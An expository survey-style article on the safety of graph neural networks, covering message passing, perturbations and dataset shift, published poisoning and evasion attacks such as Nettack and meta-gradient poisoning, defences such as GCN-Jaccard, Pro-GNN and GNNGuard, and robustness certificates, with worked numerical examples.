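# Safety of graph neural networks in training, adaptation and testing

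## Graph neural networks and the two hazards they face

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consist of items and the links between them. Fraud analysts apply GNNs to networks of accounts and payments, chemists to molecules, whose atoms are linked by bonds, and engineers to power grids. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveyed twelve such fields and described GNNs as the default class of model for data with relational structure.

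A GNN that scores well in development can still do badly in use. The graph may contain errors or deliberate changes (perturbations), or the model may have to work on a graph that differs from its training graph (dataset shift). Much of the harm from both comes from the way a GNN combines information from neighbouring items.

### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes, which represent items, and edges, which link them. A node usually has features, which are numbers that describe it, and may have a label, which is the class the model has to predict. In a payment network, a node could be an account and an edge a payment between two accounts. A feature could be the account's number of transfers per day, and the label could be "honest" or "fraudulent".

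A node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Its homophily is the share of those neighbours that belong to its own class. *Matcha* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) measures the homophily of a whole graph by averaging this share over all nodes, while Bahi uses the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The two measures can give slightly different values for the same graph.

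In a small example, four accounts, A, B, C and D, have links A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. Their only feature is the number of transfers per day, which is 1, 2, 3 and 10 respectively. D is fraudulent and the others are honest. C has degree 3 and homophily 2/3, because two of its three neighbours are also honest. D has degree 1 and homophily 0. The average homophily over nodes is 2/3, and the fraction of same-class edges is 3/4.

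Nearly all GNNs work by message passing. In each layer, every node gathers the current numbers of its neighbours, combines them into one summary, and uses the summary to update its own numbers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, write the step in two parts, which together amount to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{Update}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{Aggregate}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

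Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, and $h_v^{(k)}$ is the list of numbers that represents the node after layer $k$. The initial representation $h_v^{(0)}$ consists of the node's features. The same two functions apply at every node, and the order of the neighbours does not affect the result, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size.

A simple choice is to average a node with its neighbours. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) gives the formula:

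$$h_v^{(k+1)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(k)}\Big)$$

Training sets the weights $W$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. To do the sum by hand, let $W$ be 1. All the numbers are positive, so $\sigma$ changes nothing, and one layer gives:

- A: (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2
- B: (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2
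- C: (3 + 1 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 4
- D: (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5

A classifier then turns these values into labels. If it flags every account above 5, it correctly flags only D. But the averaging has already pulled C and D closer together, from 3 and 10 to 4 and 6.5. Averaging sharpens the signal when neighbours mostly share a class and blurs it when they do not. Bahi gives the example of fraudsters who attach themselves to honest accounts for cover.

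A second layer repeats the calculation on the new values, so A now receives information from D, two links away. After $k$ layers, a prediction depends on everything within $k$ links. According to Bahi, the size of that neighbourhood grows roughly as the average degree to the power $k$. With an average degree of 10 and three layers, a single prediction depends on about a thousand nodes.

Other GNNs differ mainly in how they combine neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the most widely used design, scales each neighbour's contribution by the degrees of both nodes. A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

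### What the model predicts, and what it has in training

In node classification, the model labels single nodes, such as accounts that may be fraudulent. In link prediction, it scores pairs of nodes, such as two people who may know each other, and a cut-off turns each score into a yes-or-no classification. In graph classification, it labels an entire graph, such as a molecule that may be toxic.

Whether the test nodes are present during training also matters. In the transductive setting, they are. A typical case is a citation network in which only some papers have a known topic. The model trains on the full network, including the features and links of the unlabelled papers, but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the model has to handle nodes or graphs that did not exist in training. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) introduced GraphSAGE, an influential model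 for unseen nodes.

Payment networks constantly gain accounts. Bahi points out that a transductive model must be retrained, or at least rerun, whenever the graph grows, and that it can score well in transductive tests by memorising positions in one graph. A high transductive score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform once deployed.

### Safety as performance against hazards

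Safety here means "performance assurance against hazards", where the hazards are external perturbations and dataset shifts. Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, give this definition in *NetSafe*. In September 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) announced the NetSafe project's $800,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation.

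Tong and He divide the work into three stages. In training, the model learns from a labelled graph. In adaptation, its developers fit it to a new graph. In testing, the model makes predictions on new data, which may include classes absent from training. Tong and He also name awareness, robustness and confidence as three aspects of safety, which together are meant to identify, endure and reduce hazards. On a plain reading, awareness means noticing a hazard, robustness means performing well despite it, and confidence means knowing how far to trust a prediction.

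Tong, quoted by Adams, gives the example of financial fraud. The perturbations include duplicate, missing and reversed entries in transaction records, as well as wrong labels where a fraud went unreported or an employee coded it as the wrong type. Dataset shifts occur when fraudsters change their behaviour to evade the current detector and when new types of fraud appear.

Perturbation is a hazard at every stage, and researchers who study attacks have treated it as one from the start. For example, a bank can duplicate a payment record the day after its model goes live, and a fraudster can pay an honest account that same day. Tong's division, which places perturbations in the training data and shifts in the two later stages, is therefore too simple.

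The grant came from the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), which sought systems that stay reliable in unpredictable environments and counted unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data as a failure in itself. The programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. NetSafe's plan to learn "realistic perturbations" fits that rule, but much of the evidence on perturbed graphs comes from studies of deliberate attack. Those studies are also relevant to accidents. If no change of ten links can alter a prediction, no accident that affects ten links can alter it either. A successful attack is weaker evidence about accidents, because the change an attacker would pick may almost never happen by chance.

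Other researchers define safety differently. Wang and colleagues divide it into reliability, generalizability and confidentiality, so their definition includes protecting private data. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with five axes: corruption, unfamiliar data, class imbalance, fairness and interpretation. It leaves out privacy, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and attacks designed around a particular defence. Under NetSafe's narrower definition, a model that leaks personal data or serves one group worse than another could still count as safe. The advantage of that definition is that researchers can measure safety by the loss of performance under a stated hazard.

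### Perturbations

A perturbation changes a graph's links, features or labels. When it is deliberate, researchers distinguish two kinds of attack by their timing. A poisoning attack perturbs the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. An evasion attack perturbs the graph after training and leaves the model's weights as they were. In both cases the attacker looks for the changed graph $G'$ that does the most harm:

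$$\max_{G'} \ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G')\big) \quad \text{with at most } \Delta \text{ changes to } G$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The weights are trained on the clean graph $G$ for evasion, but on $G'$ for poisoning. This makes the search for a poisoning attack much harder, because every candidate change also alters the trained model.

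The limit $\Delta$ is called the budget. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) counted every changed feature and every added or removed edge towards it. Many studies count only edges. Any claim about robustness needs to include the budget, since a model that withstands five changed edges may fail at fifty.

The choice between poisoning and evasion depends partly on whether learning is transductive or inductive. Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion is unrealistic for transductive models, because developers train these models on the same graph that the attacker has already changed. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) likewise pairs poisoning with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning.

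The four accounts show how graphs differ from images here. If D, the fraudster, makes one payment to A, this adds the link A–D but changes no features or weights.

| Account | One layer, original graph | One layer, link A–D added | Two layers, original graph | Two layers, link A–D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| C | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
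| D | 6.50 | 4.67 | 5.25 | 4.22 |

D drops below the threshold of 5 and escapes. With one layer, the new link changes the values of A and D, and with two layers it changes all four, including B, which took no part in the payment.

A graph neural network's prediction for one node can depend on other nodes, whereas an ordinary image classifier with fixed weights handles each picture separately. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without altering that node. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack, and they describe a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change the prediction for an account the fraudster does not control.

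An attacker can alter a pixel by a tiny amount, but a link in a graph is either present or absent, so the usual methods that follow a gradient in small steps do not apply directly. People can judge by eye whether two pictures seem the same, but they can't do this for a network of a million accounts, so researchers need another way to define an unnoticeable change.

Dependence between nodes can also help, because when a node has many neighbours, random errors among them may cancel out. Guo and colleagues randomly deleted half of all edges in four node-classification graphs, and the average accuracy of a graph attention network fell by only 1.5 percentage points, to 73.7%. Strong random noise in the features lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. DeepWalk and Node2vec, two older methods that use only the links and not the features, lost nearly ten points when the edges were deleted. An ordinary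 GNN can therefore withstand heavy random damage with little loss of accuracy, but it may still be vulnerable to a few carefully chosen links.

### Dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution it is used on. The labelled training graph is called the source graph, and the new graph, which usually has no labels, is called the target graph. Shift can occur without time passing. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) surveys systems in which several owners, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together while each keeps its own data, and the distribution may differ from one owner's data to another's.

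An attribute shift is a change in $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of node features $x$ given the class label $y$. For example, Bao and colleagues compare LinkedIn and Instagram, whose users fill in their profiles differently because the two networks serve different purposes.

A structure shift is a change in how nodes connect, or more exactly in the joint distribution of links and labels, $P(A, Y)$. LinkedIn users tend to connect with colleagues, and Instagram users with family and friends. Bao and colleagues single out two forms of it:

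- Degree shift is a change in how many neighbours nodes have. A retailer that enters a new country will find that its customers there have few purchases so far, and so few links to other customers.
- Homophily shift is a change in how often neighbours share a class. If the label is a person's occupation, a business network will probably have higher homophily than Pinterest.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is. For example, a bank where one account in a thousand is fraudulent might buy an online lender where one in a hundred is. *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) treats label shift as part of structure shift, using the identity $P(A, Y) = P(A \mid Y)\,P(Y)$. Here $P(Y)$ is the mix of classes, and $P(A \mid Y)$ describes how nodes link up given their classes.

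Concept shift is a change in what the inputs imply about the label, $P(y \mid x)$ in the simplest case. Many small transfers at night might be typical of shift workers one year and of a new scam the next. On a graph, what a link implies about the label can also change. If fraudsters who used to pay one another begin to pay honest customers, a payment from a known fraudster is no longer much evidence that the recipient is a fraudster. The homophily shift is then also a concept shift. These categories overlap, and a real target graph often shows several at once.

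Guo and colleagues also measured degree shift on six graphs, using the high-degree nodes as the familiar data and the low-degree nodes as the unfamiliar data. The most resistant of their twelve methods, GraphMAE, still lost 6.75 points of accuracy on average, several times what the graph attention network lost when half the edges were randomly deleted. The comparison is rough, since the sets of graphs differ. Part of the drop may also be unrelated to unfamiliarity, because a node with few neighbours gives any model less information.

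### A random graph with known answers

In real data, several shifts usually occur at once, and researchers cannot control their size. They therefore often use artificial graphs generated by the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which lets them set the size of the shifts. *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model to study how links and features together reveal hidden groups. Its example was a set of political blogs from the 2004 US presidential election, in which the links between blogs and the words on them both give clues to each blog's political leaning.

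The version that Bao and colleagues use has $N$ nodes in two classes of equal size. Each node draws its features from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the mean of its class, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$. Two nodes of the same class get a link with probability $p$, and two nodes of different classes with probability $q$. The average degree and the homophily follow from these:

$$d = \frac{N(p+q)}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

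With 1,000 nodes, $p = 0.016$ and $q = 0.004$, the average degree is 10 and the homophily is 0.8. Halving both probabilities produces a pure degree shift, lowering the average degree to 5 without changing the homophily. Setting both to 0.01 keeps the average degree at 10 but lowers the homophily to 0.5, so a neighbour's class carries no information about a node's own class. Moving the two class means produces an attribute shift without changing the links.

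The strength of each source of information is also adjustable. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) measures the information in the links by $\lambda^2$ and in the features by $\mu^2/\alpha$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the strengths of the link and feature signals, and $\alpha$ is the number of nodes divided by the number of features.

This control requires simplifying assumptions. Once the classes are fixed, links and features are independent, which may not be true of real customers or papers. All nodes have the same expected degree, whereas Zügner and colleagues note that degrees in real networks often roughly follow a power law, with a few nodes having very many links. Bao and colleagues' version also cannot represent label shift, because its two classes are always equal in size.

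## Small edits that change predictions, and the first defences (2018 to 2021)

By 2018, researchers knew that tiny changes to an image could mislead a classifier. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear whether graph models would be more or less vulnerable, because links between nodes can either dilute an error or spread it. Two groups working in parallel tested this in 2018, and both found that changing a handful of links, sometimes only one, could change a prediction.

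### How one link can outweigh three

Suppose a model averages a node with its neighbours and reads the class from the sign of the result. A node has the value 0.2, and its three neighbours have the values +1, +1 and −1:

$$\frac{0.2 + 1 + 1 - 1}{4} = 0.3$$

An attacker then links the node to a fourth neighbour with the value −2:

$$\frac{0.2 + 1 + 1 - 1 - 2}{5} = -0.16$$

The prediction flips.

A node with the same value of 0.2 but with twenty neighbours at +1 and ten at −1 has an average of 10.2/31, or about 0.33. The extra neighbour lowers this to 0.26, and the attacker would need six such links to flip the sign. A high degree therefore protects a node against a fixed number of changes, but not against a sufficiently extreme value, because a single neighbour at −11 would flip this node too.

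### Nettack: attacking one chosen node

Zügner and colleagues named their attack Nettack. The attacker picks a target node $v$ and looks for the changed graph $G'$, within the budget, that most favours a wrong class:

$$\max_{G'} \Big( \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \ln Z_{v,c} - \ln Z_{v,c_{\text{old}}} \Big)$$

Here $Z_{v,c}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for node $v$, and $c_{\text{old}}$ is the node's class before the attack. Once the expression is positive, the model misclassifies the target.

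Nettack avoids training a new model for every candidate graph by using a simplified model, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step. The two layers then reduce to one matrix product, so the effect of changing a single link is quick to calculate. The algorithm scores every allowed change, makes the most harmful one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. The researchers then trained a full GCN on the changed graph, so the main test was a poisoning attack.

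They also required the changes to be hard to notice. The node degrees had to pass a strict statistical test of whether they still followed the same power law. In a citation network, where the features record which words a paper's abstract contains, the attacker could add a word only if it often occurred alongside words already there. Without this rule, the attack added the word "david" to papers on neural networks.

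The main test used Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers. In each of five runs, the researchers chose 40 targets that the stand-in had classified correctly: the ten clearest cases, the ten most marginal and twenty at random. The attack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two, so a paper with three links could be attacked with five changes. The retrained GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 1% after the attack. Accuracy on the targets fell from 88% to 2% on Citeseer, another citation network, and from 93% to 6% on a network of political blogs.

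The changed graph also caused errors in models that the attacker had never examined. On Cora-ML, the accuracy of DeepWalk, which ignores features, fell from 82% to 2% on the targets. Influencer attacks through five of the target's neighbours did less damage, leaving 67% of the targets correctly classified. Adding random links from the target to nodes of other classes left 61% correctly classified, so this random direct attack did slightly more harm than the planned influencer attack.

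These figures come from attacks that allowed many changes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% even among nodes with more than 100 neighbours, but the attacker could make more than 100 changes for each of them. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, argue that Nettack's way of choosing targets may also underrepresent high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack. They retested it with 50 targets, including the ten of highest and the ten of lowest degree, and allowed one changed edge per target. After retraining, the GCN misclassified 33% of the targets on Cora and 36% on Citeseer. The GCN was therefore still vulnerable, but the "1% correct" result depends on how many changes the attacker can make and which nodes are targeted.

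### One deleted link

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, studied evasion attacks. For each target node, the attacker could delete one link within two steps of it.

The researchers varied how much the attacker knew. With full access to the model, the attack used the model's gradients, which show how strongly each possible link affects the error. With access only to the model's confidence scores, it used a genetic algorithm that combined and mutated sets of changes. With access only to the predicted labels, the researchers trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. It chose one end of a link and then the other, and received +1 if the final prediction was wrong and −1 if it was right.

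| Accuracy of the GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.0% | 71.6% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 78.5% | 67.6% | 87.4% |
| Attacker who sees only labels | 71.2% | 62.7% | 85.4% |
| Best possible deletion | 70.7% | 62.5% | 85.2% |

The finance graph covered one day of transactions from an online marketplace, with about 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards as nodes. The GCN had to identify abnormal transactions, and the best deletion attack lowered its score by only 3.5 points. On the citation networks, an attacker who saw only labels did almost as much damage as an exhaustive search. This matters because Nettack's stand-in model needs the training labels, which are not always practical to get, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020).

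A change to real data might alter the correct answer as well as the prediction. Dai and colleagues ruled this out by having models count the separate pieces of artificial graphs, for which the correct count was always known. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, changes that did not affect the correct count cut one model's accuracy from 97.9% to 42.5%.

Their own defence was simple: they randomly dropped links during training. This reduced the effect of the attacks by only about one percentage point.

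### Poisoning a whole graph

Nettack and the single-link attacks aimed at one node at a time. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, instead set out to lower a model's accuracy across the entire graph. They wrote poisoning as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{G'} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(G')\big)$$

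The developer trains the model as well as possible on the poisoned graph (the inner level), and the attacker picks the graph for which even the best training gives a bad model (the outer level). Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so there are nearly 8 trillion ways to change just two pairs, too many to try one by one.

Their solution was to treat the graph as a hyperparameter, which is a setting that developers normally tune to improve training. Training consists of many small steps, each of which depends on the graph:

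$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(G)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. By differentiating back through all these steps (100 in the experiments), the attacker obtains a meta-gradient, which estimates how a small change in each link would alter the error after training. The attack uses the meta-gradient only to rank whole changes, each of which adds or removes one link:

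$$S(u,v) = \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{a_{uv}} \cdot (1 - 2a_{uv})$$

The entry $a_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ have a link and 0 otherwise. The bracket flips the sign for existing links because they can only be removed. The attack makes the change with the highest score, recomputes the meta-gradient and repeats. The attacker does not know the labels of the test nodes, so the most effective version used a model's predictions instead.

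Changing 5% of the edges raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer. That made it less accurate on Citeseer than a simple classifier that ignored the edges. An attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes still raised the error on Cora-ML to 21.2%, but changed 10% of the edges to do so.

The damage was mostly in the trained weights. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested the weights learned from the clean and poisoned graphs on both graphs. Weights from the clean graph classified 85% of nodes correctly on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. Restoring the correct edges after training would therefore not repair such a model, and the developer would have to retrain it.

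### Removing links between dissimilar nodes

In the meta-gradient attack on Cora-ML, 71.4% of the harmful changes added a link between nodes of different classes. This does not fully explain the damage, because random changes that added links between classes and removed links within a class raised the error only to 18.0%. Defenders could still look for this pattern.

A defender does not know the classes of most nodes but can compare their features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, did so with the Jaccard similarity:

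$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

For two papers, $M_{11}$ is the number of words in both, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words in only one of them. If one paper has the words "graph", "node" and "network" and another has "graph" and "kernel", they share one word out of four, and their similarity is 0.25. In one attack on a paper with three links, Nettack removed a link to a fairly similar paper and added links to two papers that shared no words with it.

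Wu and colleagues first let the model learn a weight for every link. In one case, Nettack had made a GCN misclassify a paper with 99.8% confidence. With learned weights, the GCN classified the same paper correctly with 91.2% confidence, and it gave low weights to most of the links between dissimilar papers. They then found a method that takes less computation, now known as GCN-Jaccard, which deletes every link whose two ends have a similarity of zero before training begins.

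Against Nettack, this raised accuracy for 40 attacked nodes from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs changed by at most 0.2 points. Similar gains against three other attacks led the researchers to call the defence attack-independent "to some degree". But none of the four attacks accounted for the filter, and an attacker who knew about it could choose nodes from another class that share at least one word with the target.

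### Low-rank approximation

GCN-SVD, a defence by Entezari and colleagues, uses the overall structure of links and needs no features. It starts from the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In a graph made of communities, a few strong patterns describe most of the links. According to *DefenseVGAE* (2020), Entezari and colleagues observed that Nettack mainly altered the weak patterns, so they kept only the strong ones.

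In a small example, two groups of three nodes have all possible links within each group and none between them, and every node also has a link to itself. The adjacency matrix has rank 2, with two singular values of 3. One forged link between the groups raises the rank to 4, and the singular values become 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Keeping only the two largest singular values reduces the forged link's weight from 1 to about 0.56 and leaves the genuine links between different nodes at 0.97 or more. It also creates new links, with weights of up to about 0.2, between nodes that were not linked.

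The method can discard useful information, because an unusual but genuine link between communities looks just like a forged one. An attack spread over the whole graph can also create patterns strong enough that the method keeps them.

### Learning a cleaner graph

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, combined both ideas and made the cleaning part of training. Their method, Pro-GNN, replaces the given adjacency matrix $A$ with a learned matrix $S$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

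$$\min_{S,\theta} \ \|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha \|S\|_1 + \beta \|S\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \Big\| \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \Big\|^2 + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S)$$

The terms have these purposes, in order:

- keep the learned graph close to the given one
- keep the number and weight of links small
- keep the singular values small, which favours a low rank
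- penalise links between nodes with different features $x$, adjusted for their degrees $d$
- keep the GNN's error on the labelled nodes low

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. Training alternates between improving the graph and improving the GNN's weights. The drawback is the size of $S$, which has nearly 389 million entries for PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers.

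Jin and colleagues compared the defences under the meta-gradient attack, with changes equal to 25% of the edges (a faster approximation of the attack on PubMed):

| Accuracy | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, attacked | PubMed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 75.5% |
| GCN-SVD | 80.6% | 52.1% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 82.1% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 83.7% |
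| GCN without any links | not given | 62.1% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0% | 69.7% | 69.0% | 86.8% |

Pro-GNN was 22 percentage points more accurate than the plain GCN on Cora. At this attack budget, the two older filters did worse on all three attacked graphs than a model that ignored the links. The attack did not change the node features, which favours any defence that relies on them. Without the feature term, Pro-GNN's accuracy on the attacked Cora graph dropped from 69.7% to 56.5%.

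### Weighting neighbours by similarity

GNNGuard leaves the stored graph alone and changes how much each neighbour counts. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed it as an addition to existing GNNs. In every layer it measures the cosine similarity between a node's current numbers and those of each neighbour, meaning how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It turns the similarities into weights and sets a link's weight to zero if a learned score falls below a threshold. To stop the graph from changing abruptly between layers, it then mixes in the weight from the layer before:

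$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\, \omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1 - \beta)\, \hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$ is the new weight of the link in layer $k$, and $\beta$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. GCN-Jaccard, by comparison, evaluates each link once, using the raw features.

In one case, four fake citations to papers on artificial intelligence made a GNN misclassify a paper on internet technology. After retraining with GNNGuard, the model classified it correctly. Zhang and Zitnik reported that, across five GNNs and four datasets, GNNGuard outperformed earlier defences by an average of 15.3% against direct attacks on chosen nodes. Under the meta-gradient attack on 25% of Cora's edges, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9%.

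The paper also reports that GNNGuard restored accuracy to about its level before the attack, which is true for Citeseer but not for a graph of disease-related proteins. On Citeseer, a GCN recovered from 17.5% to 72.0%, against 72.1% without an attack. On the protein graph, the GCN recovered from 21.5% to only 43.0%, against 68.2% without an attack.

### Robust averaging

Similarity filters try to recognise forged links. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, instead replaced the average, since a single extreme neighbour can move it by any amount. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can push a result arbitrarily far. It is close to zero for an average of many values and one half, the best possible, for the medoid, which is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others.

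Picking a single point does not suit gradient-based training, so the Soft Medoid takes a weighted average in which central points count for more:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_j \|x_j - x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q \exp\big(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_j \|x_j - x_q\|\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strict it is. A value near zero gives the medoid, and a very large value gives the ordinary average.

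In the small example above, the values after the attack were 0.2, +1, +1, −1 and −2. With $T = 1$, the forged neighbour at −2 gets less than 1% of the weight, and the result is 0.35 instead of −0.16, so the prediction does not flip. If the attacker adds a second neighbour at −2, the result falls to −0.35 and the prediction flips, although only two of the six values are forged. The breakdown point guarantees only that a minority of bad values cannot push the result arbitrarily far, so the predicted class can still change.

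Geisler and colleagues reported that the method improved robustness to changed links by a factor of 3 on Cora-ML and 5.5 on Citeseer, and by a factor of 8 for low-degree nodes. However, it compares every pair of a node's neighbours, so the computation grows with the square of the node's degree.

### Graphs where neighbours differ

GCN-Jaccard, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard all treat links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious. This is reasonable in a citation network, where papers mostly cite others on the same topic. In a graph with low homophily, genuine links often join nodes of different classes, so these defences may remove links that carry information.

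A filter that deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features can fail when genuine links join different kinds of nodes. Suppose a model has to tell buyers from sellers in a marketplace where links record sales. Every genuine link joins a buyer to a seller, whose features probably differ, so the filter would delete real sales. It would keep a forged link between two sellers, whose features are probably similar. Fraud detection can face the same problem when fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers.

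Zhang and Zitnik recognised that earlier defences relied on homophily, and they tested GNNGuard on artificial graphs without features. A node's class in these graphs was its structural role, such as a corner of a small house-shaped pattern. They replaced feature similarity with a comparison of the small patterns around each node, and the best accuracy under attack rose from 45.0% without a defence to 77.5%. But the defender had to know beforehand to compare structural roles, and the method still relies on linked nodes being alike in some respect. The test is therefore weak evidence that GNNGuard would work on real graphs with low homophily, where the useful kind of similarity may be unknown or absent.

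The Soft Medoid gives more weight to neighbours near the centre of the neighbourhood, without comparing them with the node itself. If a few unusual neighbours reveal the node's class, they will get little weight too.

### What researchers believed by 2021

The prevailing, optimistic view was that attacks leave a statistical trace, such as dissimilar neighbours or a higher rank, and that removing it recovers most of the lost accuracy. Jin and colleagues concluded that Pro-GNN could withstand various types of attack, since it had also done well against Nettack and random links. Geisler and colleagues were more cautious. They considered defence against changed links an unsolved problem, noted that adversarial training (training on attacked examples) did not seem to help, and warned that attackers can often bypass defences built on rules of thumb.

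The experiments could not settle the matter, because the attacks were mostly Nettack and the meta-gradient method, both computed on an undefended stand-in. That measures protection against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Against such an attacker the gains can be large: in the one-edge retest by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack's success on Cora fell from 33% of targets for a plain GCN to 7% for GNNGuard. Adaptive attacks later undid much of the protection, and those on GCN-Jaccard joined different classes as often as attacks on a plain GCN did, according to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*

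## Proofs that a bounded change cannot alter a prediction (2019 to 2026)

GCN-Jaccard, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard each withstood some attacks, but none guaranteed protection against untried attacks. A certificate provides such a guarantee by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a given prediction. Researchers published the first certificates for GNNs in 2019, initially for changes to features and then for changes to links. Later work also covered wrong training labels and changes to whole nodes, but most tests still use small citation networks.

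### What a certificate guarantees

The four accounts are few enough to check by hand. With one layer of averaging, honest account A has the value 2, and the model flags values above 5. A's value depends only on the existing links A–B and A–C and the missing link A–D. The most harmful single change adds A–D and raises the value to 4. The most harmful pair of changes also deletes A–B, giving (1 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 4.67. This proves that no two link changes can make the model flag A. Three changes can, by leaving D as A's only neighbour and raising the value to 5.5. There is no such proof for D, because adding one link is enough to stop the model from flagging it.

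On a real graph, nobody can check every case. Cora-ML offers about $10^{59}$ ways to change ten links. Researchers therefore work with the worst-case margin:

$$m^*(v) = \min_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \ \min_{c \neq y} \big( z_{v,y}(G') - z_{v,c}(G') \big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the set of all graphs within the budget, $y$ is the predicted class, and $z_{v,c}$ is the model's score for class $c$ at node $v$. If $m^*(v)$ is positive, no allowed change can alter the prediction. A positive lower bound on $m^*(v)$ proves the same thing and is often much easier to compute. If the bound is negative, the node may still be safe, unless someone finds a graph within the budget that changes the prediction.

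A certificate covers only the kind of change its budget allows. If C's transfers rise from 3 to 20 a day, A's value becomes 7.67 and the model flags A, although no link has changed. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. If A were really a fraudster, the same proof would mean that no two changed links could correct the mistake. Many studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and provably stable. A certificate also does not show that the changes in its budget are the ones likely to happen. Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee, about how often a set of labels contains the true one.

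### Bounding the output when features change

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, produced the first certificate for GNNs. It covers binary features, like the word features in citation networks. The attacker can change at most $Q$ feature values in total and at most 1% of the features of any one node, but cannot change the links.

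The method first discards every node beyond the reach of the two-layer GCN. It then works out the lowest and highest value that each hidden unit could take under any allowed change. The obstacle is the non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a unit whose input $x$ can lie between $R < 0$ and $S > 0$, the method allows any output $h$ that satisfies

$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq x, \qquad h \leq \frac{S(x - R)}{S - R}$$

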